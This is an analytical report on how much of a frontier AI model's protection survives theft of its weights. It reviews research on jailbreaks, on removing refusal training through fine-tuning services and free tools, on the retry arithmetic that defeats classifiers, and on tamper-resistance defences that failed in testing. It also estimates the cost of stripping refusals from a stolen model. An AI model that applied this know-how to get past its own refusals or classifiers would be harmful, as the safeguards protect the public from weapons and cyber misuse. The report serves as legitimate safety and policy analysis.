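| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | Performance like that of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
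| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from an expert | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. The Amazon bypass would score 0 for capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do the same work. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably score high on capability gain and scope, but they would score low on ease of discovery if outsiders could not find them without AISI's special access.

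Capability gain is measured against what other available tools can do, so the baseline changes as those tools improve. A product that anyone can jailbreak for $58 is one of those tools. If its model is about as capable as a better-defended product's, its availability can lower the score of a jailbreak on the better-defended product.

The top score for capability gain, 3, corresponds to the helpful-only baseline, and a jailbreak's score can depend on the safeguards around the model. For example, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced the model's ability when blocking was off, but it failed completely against the final safeguards. It could therefore score 3 against a stolen copy of the model and 0 against OpenAI's product.

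## What happens to refusal training once an attacker holds the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a model protected only by its refusal training. Because the refusals are stored in the weights, the thief can remove them with further training. The thief only has to do this once and can then ask plainly, while a customer has to word each request to get past the refusals.

Refusal training leaves most of the knowledge behind the refused answers in the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in their initial training on vast amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model when not to use that knowledge.

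Developers' own helpful-only models show that a frontier model works without refusals. But developers can make these models by leaving out refusal training, so they don't show how easily an outsider could undo that training in a finished product. Researchers have no stolen frontier model to test, so they use open-weight models and fine-tuning services as stand-ins. Fine-tuning services let customers train a company's closed model further on their own data.

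### OpenAI's test of its own open model

Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA. The original model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, which also improved its web browsing, the model scored above the researchers' approximate human expert baseline of 20 per cent.

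Weak refusal training can't explain this result, because OpenAI had used its latest safety methods on the model. Wallace and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the cost of removing the refusals. They assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but that budget also covered attempts to make the model better at biology and hacking.

Those further attempts indicate that an attacker who removes refusals mainly gains the use of abilities the model already had. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, and the extra training raised its scores only slightly, within the margin of error.

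OpenAI released gpt-oss because the modified model's abilities were limited. That model scored below a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on most of the company's biology tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach the "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity. The same might not be true of a stolen frontier model, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology when it ran this study.

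### Closed models changed through fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services provide evidence about models whose weights are not public. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. It used StrongREJECT, which scores replies to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they comply. The most effective fine-tuning method consistently brought the models' scores close to 1. Jobs on the closed models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

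Murphy and colleagues also used MMLU, a broad exam-style test, to check whether four OpenAI models had become less capable. Three scored about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some accuracy. Ordinary jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, as the attacks on Claude Opus 4 did, but a thief who modifies the model can usually avoid this.

OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted the Anthropic model, screened customers' training data for harmful content. The researchers got past the screening, but it limited the data they could submit. A thief who trains a stolen copy on his own machines faces no screening, so in that respect removing the refusal training would be easier for him than it was in these tests.

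### What tests of open models add in 2026

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported that a little further training could remove refusals from open models, and that even training on harmless data could weaken them. Many early attacks only partly removed the refusals or made the model's answers worse. Researchers have since confirmed that refusals are easy to remove and shown that this can be done without making the answers worse.

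*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, used nine methods to modify 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including five that other researchers had hardened. It searched for the most harmful version of each model that lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU. With the most effective method, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, and the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

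The limit on lost capability is important because, without it, the search produced a version of one Qwen model that readily answered harmful requests but whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. That version would be of little use to anyone planning an attack, but it would look very dangerous if judged only by how rarely it refused.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored more than 130 models on how consistently they refused requests that someone plotting an attack might make, giving more weight to the gravest subjects. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 97 out of 100, and about 3 after someone removed its refusals. Every model modified this way failed the test. The organisation's director had already described an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on such models in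 a July commentary for CTC at West Point, a counter-terrorism research centre.

Removing refusals no longer takes a research team. Tech Against Terrorism says that free tools can do it to smaller models in minutes, and it counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. In the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the maker of one tool says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also says that models modified with his tool have been downloaded 13 million times.

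| Models | After modification | Capability | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | Refusals near 0% | Maintained on general benchmarks | Not reported separately |
| Closed models from three companies (Murphy and colleagues) | Close to the maximum harmfulness score | Similar for three of the four models checked | About $50 a job |
| 21 open models (Hossain and colleagues) | Worst-case score above 0.74 out of 1 for each | At most a tenth lost, by design | Not reported |
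| Llama 3.1 8B (CBS News) | Safety score down from 97 to about 3 | Not reported | Free; minutes for smaller models |

None of these scores shows that a person could carry out what the model describes, as Tech Against Terrorism notes about its own test. Removing refusals exposes only the ability a model already has, which may be limited. AISI tested 14 models on fraud and found that text-based models gave little practical help, though uncensored open models posed more risk than guarded closed ones, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026).

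### When there is little to remove

An attacker may not need to modify the model to use it for cyberattacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards hardly affected its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the most capable open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times. AISI adds that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

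The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts.

The same study's result for closed models is more directly relevant to theft. With their system-level safeguards switched off, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. If these were the ordinary models and not helpful-only variants, their refusal training did little to prevent the attack. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 with blocking turned off suggest the same, though neither result covers biology.

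### From stand-ins to a stolen frontier model

The stand-ins are smaller than a stolen frontier model would be. Most of the models that Hossain and colleagues tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A more limited check on two larger models found no extra resistance. Modified the same way, Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion, while Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion and 0.81 at 8 billion. OpenAI's result extends the range to roughly 120 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and the leading closed models may be of a similar size, though their developers don't disclose it.

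Larger models raise the cost. Murphy and colleagues' jobs on open models with about 8 billion parameters took 15 minutes on average on H100s, a type of processor common in AI data centres. Kimi K3 is 350 times as large. If the small job used one processor and the work grew in proportion to size, the larger job would need about 88 processor-hours, or roughly $260 at $3 an hour. This estimate is rough because the small job may have used several processors and splitting a model across many machines wastes capacity. But even a cost a hundred times higher, $26,000, would be far below the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed.

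Running a stolen model is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and processing text requires more. Moonshot recommends publicly available software for running Kimi K3, whereas a thief who took only the weights of a closed model might have to rebuild the company's software. These difficulties could stop an amateur, but they hinder any use of the model and aren't specific to its refusals. Anyone who can run the copy has already solved much of the problem of training it further, although training needs more memory.

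A thief might also weaken the refusals unintentionally by compressing the model to fit it on fewer processors. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

So far, a model's architecture seems to have little effect on whether its refusal training can be removed. Researchers have removed it from models made by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including closed models whose designs they did not know.

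Differences in training leave more room for doubt, because outsiders don't have the weights of Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6, and their developers may have trained them to refuse in ways that are harder to undo. The available evidence gives no strong reason to expect this. Murphy and colleagues found that newer models were in several cases more vulnerable than older ones. Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, with mixed results. Qwen3 models became slightly more resistant, with the average score under deliberate attack falling from 0.84 to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Llama 3 models became slightly more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers.

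A capable thief could therefore probably remove most refusals from a current frontier model for much less than it would cost to steal and run it. The cost estimate is less certain than the expectation that removal would work.

### Attempts to make refusals resist modification

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards survive changes to the weights. Some simulate an attack during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Others try to disrupt the internal processes that produce harmful answers. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any such safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require more effort.

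Defences against harmful training have performed worse in independent tests than their developers claimed. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, according to Casper and colleagues. When other teams attack the defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Even resistance to thousands of steps might add only minutes of work and tens of dollars to an attack. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* said in 2025 that attackers could undo existing defences within minutes.

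Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences harder by applying each to three models and then searching for the best attack on the result. Four left the average harmfulness score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that the models scored 7 to 9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, about the same as guessing. Attackers could still get harmful replies from those damaged models. The seventh defence, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

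A version of TAR that its inventors released did better, reducing the worst-case score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But it cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 to 18 per cent before anyone attacked it. A company is unlikely to sell a frontier model damaged this much, so stolen weights probably won't have this kind of protection.

Researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, and it lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. Defences of this sort might stop a customer of a fine-tuning service, where the company can limit the training, but a thief can train for longer.

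This problem is still unsolved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that someone with the weights can make, and recommends testing modified versions of models before release.

Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training differs from refusal training because an attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned. According to the University of Oxford (2025), one language model trained this way withstood more than 300 million tokens of targeted fine-tuning. However, UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that the protection was not necessarily durable in protein models.

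## How much of the measured protection is lost with the weights

A stolen model loses its classifiers immediately, and it loses its refusals once the thief trains the copy further. Comparing the success rates that Sharma and colleagues measured on the guarded system, the refusal-only model and the helpful-only model gives a rough idea of how much protection is lost at each stage.

### Dividing the protection between the layers

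In the test with generated chemical-weapons attacks, refusal training and classifiers together cut the success rate from close to 100 per cent to 4.4 per cent, a drop of about 95.6 percentage points. Removing the classifiers raises the rate to 86 per cent, which undoes about 85 per cent of that drop (81.6 points), and also removing the refusals undoes the rest.

| | Chemical-weapons attacks | Bounty prompts |
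|---|---|---|
| Success on the guarded system | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Success after losing the classifiers | 86% | About 14% |
| Success after losing the refusals too | Close to 100% | About 16% |
| Share of the protection lost with the classifiers | 85% | 87% |
| Share lost with the refusals | 15% | 13% |

Sharma and colleagues published the success rates but not these shares, which come from subtracting one rate from another. The 14 and 16 per cent are approximate, and rounding alone could put the classifiers' share of the bounty protection anywhere from 81 to 93 per cent. In the other test, the helpful-only rate depends on how the researchers filtered the attacks. The two shares are similar partly because both tests used jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may not hold for other products.

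The split also depends on which safeguard is removed first. If refusal training were removed first, leaving only the classifiers, the success rate of the chemical-weapons attacks would be between 4.4 and 18.4 per cent. Refusal training would then account for 0 to 15 per cent of the protection, and the classifiers for the other 85 to 100 per cent. Theft always removes the classifiers first, so the relevant figure for theft is 85 per cent.

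Percentage points may still understate the loss. A fall from 100 to 86 per cent and a fall from 18.4 to 4.4 per cent are both 14 points, but the first stops one in seven of the attacks that would have succeeded and the second stops three in four. The average number of attempts needed for one success is closer to what an attacker cares about. It is about 23 for the guarded system (1/0.044), 1.2 for the refusal-only model and 1 for the helpful-only model. By this measure, the classifiers account for about 99 per cent of the extra attempts the guarded system requires compared with the helpful-only model.

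### People who simply ask

All of these figures are for people who use jailbreaks. Tests by Yeo and colleagues showed that refusal training does much better against people who ask openly for help with something harmful. Refusal training provides nearly all the protection against someone who gives up after a refusal, so losing the classifiers makes almost no difference in that case.

The classifiers' share of the protection therefore depends on how many people try to get past a refusal. If half of all harmful requests were plain ones that refusal training always stopped, and the other half were like the chemical-weapons attacks, the success rate would be 43 per cent without classifiers and 2.2 per cent with them, so the classifiers would provide about 42 per cent of the protection. If nine in ten requests were plain, the classifiers would provide only 8 per cent.

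Those mixtures describe a thief poorly, though they may describe a company's customers. Someone who has broken into a well-defended company is unlikely to stop when the model declines a question. If the thief publishes the weights, some people who download them might stop at a refusal, but only one person has to remove the refusals and share the result, as people already do with open models.

### Repeated attempts

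The 4.4 per cent rate applies to one attempt, and an attacker can make many. With 50 independent attempts at a question, the chance of at least one success would be about 89 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.044)^50 ≈ 0.89

Sixteen attempts on the model with classifiers would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. On the refusal-only model, where 86 per cent of attempts succeed, two would give a 98 per cent chance. The gap between the two models' chances of at least one success shrinks from about 82 percentage points after one attempt to about 11 after 50.

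The chance of at least one success is lower when attempts resemble one another. If the 50 attempts were ten different ideas in five versions each, and all five versions of an idea worked or failed together, the chance would fall from 89 to 36 per cent. If all 50 were versions of a single idea, it would be 4.4 per cent.

Questions also differ in difficulty, as they did in Anthropic's first bounty. Suppose attacks succeed 8.6 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 0.2 per cent on the other half, which still averages 4.4 per cent. Fifty independent attempts at each question would succeed on 99 per cent of the easier questions but only about 10 per cent of the harder ones, so an attacker who needed one of the harder answers would usually fail.

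A host can also limit repeated attempts by banning accounts. On average, about 48 of the 50 attempts would fail, and each one that a classifier blocked would leave a record. The chance of a success before the ban would be about 36 per cent if the host closed the account after ten failures and about 13 per cent if it did so after three, unless the attacker kept opening new accounts. Low success rates and account bans therefore reinforce each other, and stealing the weights removes both.

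Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to hold indefinitely. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that it expected Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. AISI's interim results in the card show why those updates matter. The testers found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long task.

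AISI warned against using those times to compare Fable 5 with other products, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test. Safeguards that last for days can be useful if the company responds within days. But Anthropic cannot update a stolen copy, so an attack that works on it once will keep working.

### Projects with many steps

A weapons project would need answers to many questions, which makes a low success rate more useful to the defence. Take a project with ten steps, each of which requires a detailed answer that the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is:

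0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

The 60 per cent comes from the best contestant in Anthropic's first bounty. With the credit that Sharma and colleagues give for partial answers, someone facing the safeguards has about a 7 per cent chance of finishing, compared with about 60 per cent for someone with an unrestricted copy. Losing the safeguards therefore makes success about eight times as likely.

The difference grows with the number of steps. For a 50-step project, the same assumptions give a chance of about 8 per cent with an unrestricted model and about two in a million with the guarded one, a reduction of roughly 36,000 times. The paper estimates a reduction of about 100,000 times, based on random samples from the model.

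Such large ratios depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. The table shows how much the simple ten-step result changes under other assumptions. Each retry has the same 60 per cent chance of success, and in the other cases the average chance at each step remains 60 per cent.

| Assumption | Chance of getting all ten answers |
|---|---|
| Nine steps at about 66% and one difficult step at 10% | 0.2% |
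| Ten independent steps, one attempt at each | 0.6% |
| One attacker in ten has an attack that works at every step | 10% |
| One retry at each failed step | 17% |
| Two retries at each failed step | 52% |
| One attack works at all ten steps or at none | 60% |

A single difficult step cuts the attacker's chances to a third, but retries and universal jailbreaks, which work on every question, raise them far more. With two retries, the attacker is nearly a hundred times as likely to get all ten answers. The protection estimated with the multi-step model therefore exists only if the host can limit retries and stop universal jailbreaks.

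The host can limit misuse to some extent by banning accounts and by updating its classifiers when it finds a new attack, but neither measure limits someone who has stolen the weights. Even if the thief kept the refusals, an 86 per cent success rate per attempt and two retries at each step would give him a 97 per cent chance of getting all ten answers, if the attempts were independent. Once he removes the refusals, his remaining difficulties are the model's mistakes and the work of carrying out the task.

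### What a jailbreak costs in quality

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may receive a worse answer than the model could have given. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, which cut its GPQA Diamond score from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with the first and 49 per cent with the second. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The first attack therefore removed about 85 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

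Someone with an unrestricted copy avoids this loss, but a more recent study by Anthropic researchers suggests that the loss is now much smaller for customers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tested ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, since a real attacker would look for the best one. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when it could think for as long as possible.

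More capable models seem to stay more useful when jailbroken partly because they can decode disguised requests that confuse weaker models. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less useful in safety arguments for their products.

The 7.7 per cent average is an imperfect measure of the loss a real attacker would face, because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. AISI's automated attack does get past them, and it lowered Opus 4.6's scores by only about 2 per cent. This kind of attack also took the most resources to develop, so attackers with fewer resources might have to accept a larger loss.

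A small loss per answer can add up over a project. If each answer were 7.7 per cent less likely to be correct, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would fall by about 55 per cent, because 0.923^10 is about 0.45. If each were 2 per cent less likely to be correct, that chance would fall by about 18 per cent. The loss could also be greater on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked through a task on its own, and a selection of the jailbreaks cut its performance by an average of 40 per cent.

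A thief would probably lose very little of the model's performance even before removing the refusals. Many of the jailbreaks that reduce performance most disguise the request or the answer, which helps to get past a classifier but is often unnecessary without one. Attacks that used no code or cipher generally reduced the scores of all but the smallest model by less than 10 per cent. If the thief fine-tunes the copy, the loss may disappear. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the loss ranged from almost nothing for fine-tuning to more than 90 per cent for attacks that had another language model rewrite the question.

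### Which attackers gain

Arguably, the people most able to steal a model have the least need to escape its classifiers. Anthropic designed its original Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop people with a basic technical education. A state with a skilled intelligence service also has trained scientists, and it could pay a team to look for jailbreaks for months, as AISI did. Such a team might therefore gain less from an unrestricted copy than a novice would. In an invented example, if the team already had an 80 per cent chance of getting what it wanted from the guarded product and the novice had a 5 per cent chance, the copy could add at most 20 percentage points to the team's chance and 95 to the novice's.

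On this view, the greatest danger is that a thief publishes the weights, because novices who could not steal them could then use them. The barrier is then gone for everyone who can run the model, and the company cannot restore it. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of data-centre processors, which would exclude most individuals at first, but one group with enough hardware could sell access to many others.

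A state would gain more from stealing the weights than the argument implies. Using a hosted product for a secret weapons programme means sending questions about it to a foreign company, which may keep records and share them with its government. Running a stolen copy avoids that risk, which is a benefit even to a state that could have broken the classifiers. The state can also train the copy on its own secret data.

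Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 is another reason to doubt that skilled attackers have little to gain. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and make them more likely to succeed.

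The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise in which six PhD biologists each worked with a specialist in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such an expert produced better plans than all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

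Six teams are too few to show how much the model helped, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model rarely produced original ideas and often made optimistic plans that it later had to correct. Anthropic assessed its own product, although outside experts did some of the testing and grading.

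Even so, the results suggest that experts benefit too. In the chemistry tests, people with more expertise got more out of the model. The human tests of weapons-related work generally used an earlier helpful-only version, which is close to what a thief would have after removing the refusals. Anthropic had also extended its classifiers to cover more expert work by then. Fable 5 has a new set that restricts advanced biological research, so a skilled biologist would lose more by using the guarded product than they would have in 2025.

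Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of reaching the unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority, or that they were more likely to get access to Mythos 5 than to other models on the market. That comparison covers only the likelihood of access. If Mythos 5 is more capable than the other models, an equal chance of theft still means a greater risk.

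The answer may therefore differ between known and new weapons. A public leak would matter most for known weapons, where the classifiers mainly stop people who lack basic expertise. New weapons require expert teams and a lot of money, so theft by a state could be serious even if the weights never became public. There is little independent evidence on either case, since the most detailed published assessment of Mythos 5 comes from the company that built it.

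### What a thief could get elsewhere

The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could have used instead. Anthropic's safeguards are meant to prevent uplift, which it defines as help that malicious actors could not have received from other sources. Those sources now include open models without refusals and products that are easy to jailbreak, such as Grok 4.5. Losing the classifiers does the most damage where the stolen model can do things that these alternatives cannot.

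Fable 5's design makes it possible to estimate part of this difference. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, because Anthropic built both on the same model. When a customer's cybersecurity request to Fable 5 is flagged, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The system card compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested with its safeguards switched off.

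| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete working exploits in a test based on Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Progress towards full exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities | 83.8% | 78.1% |

A thief would gain about 80 percentage points over a customer limited to Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test, but fewer than 6 in reproducing known vulnerabilities, so the benefit of the theft depends heavily on the task. The advantage might be somewhat larger than the table shows, because Anthropic also applies safeguards to the public version of Opus 4.8.

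Mythos 5 attempted these tasks despite its refusal training, as other models had done in similar tests. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the Chrome tasks, but on average only after 27 turns, during which the model may already have done useful work. None of the attempts used a jailbreak, so for these tasks the classifiers provided most of the protection even against people who simply asked.

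In biology, the gap between the two models looks smaller on the one knowledge test that is easy to compare. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on a difficult set of virology questions and Opus 4.8 scored 47 per cent, while human experts averaged 22 per cent. An open model that scored 47 per cent would make the theft of Mythos 5 less harmful. But Opus 4.8 also has classifiers against biological misuse, so it is an alternative to the stolen model only for people who can jailbreak it.

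The thief's advantage also shrinks over time, because the stolen copy doesn't get the company's later improvements while open models keep improving. Once an open model can do the same harmful work, the classifiers would prevent little misuse even if the weights had not been stolen. Until then, the thief has an ability that others lack, and the company cannot take it back.
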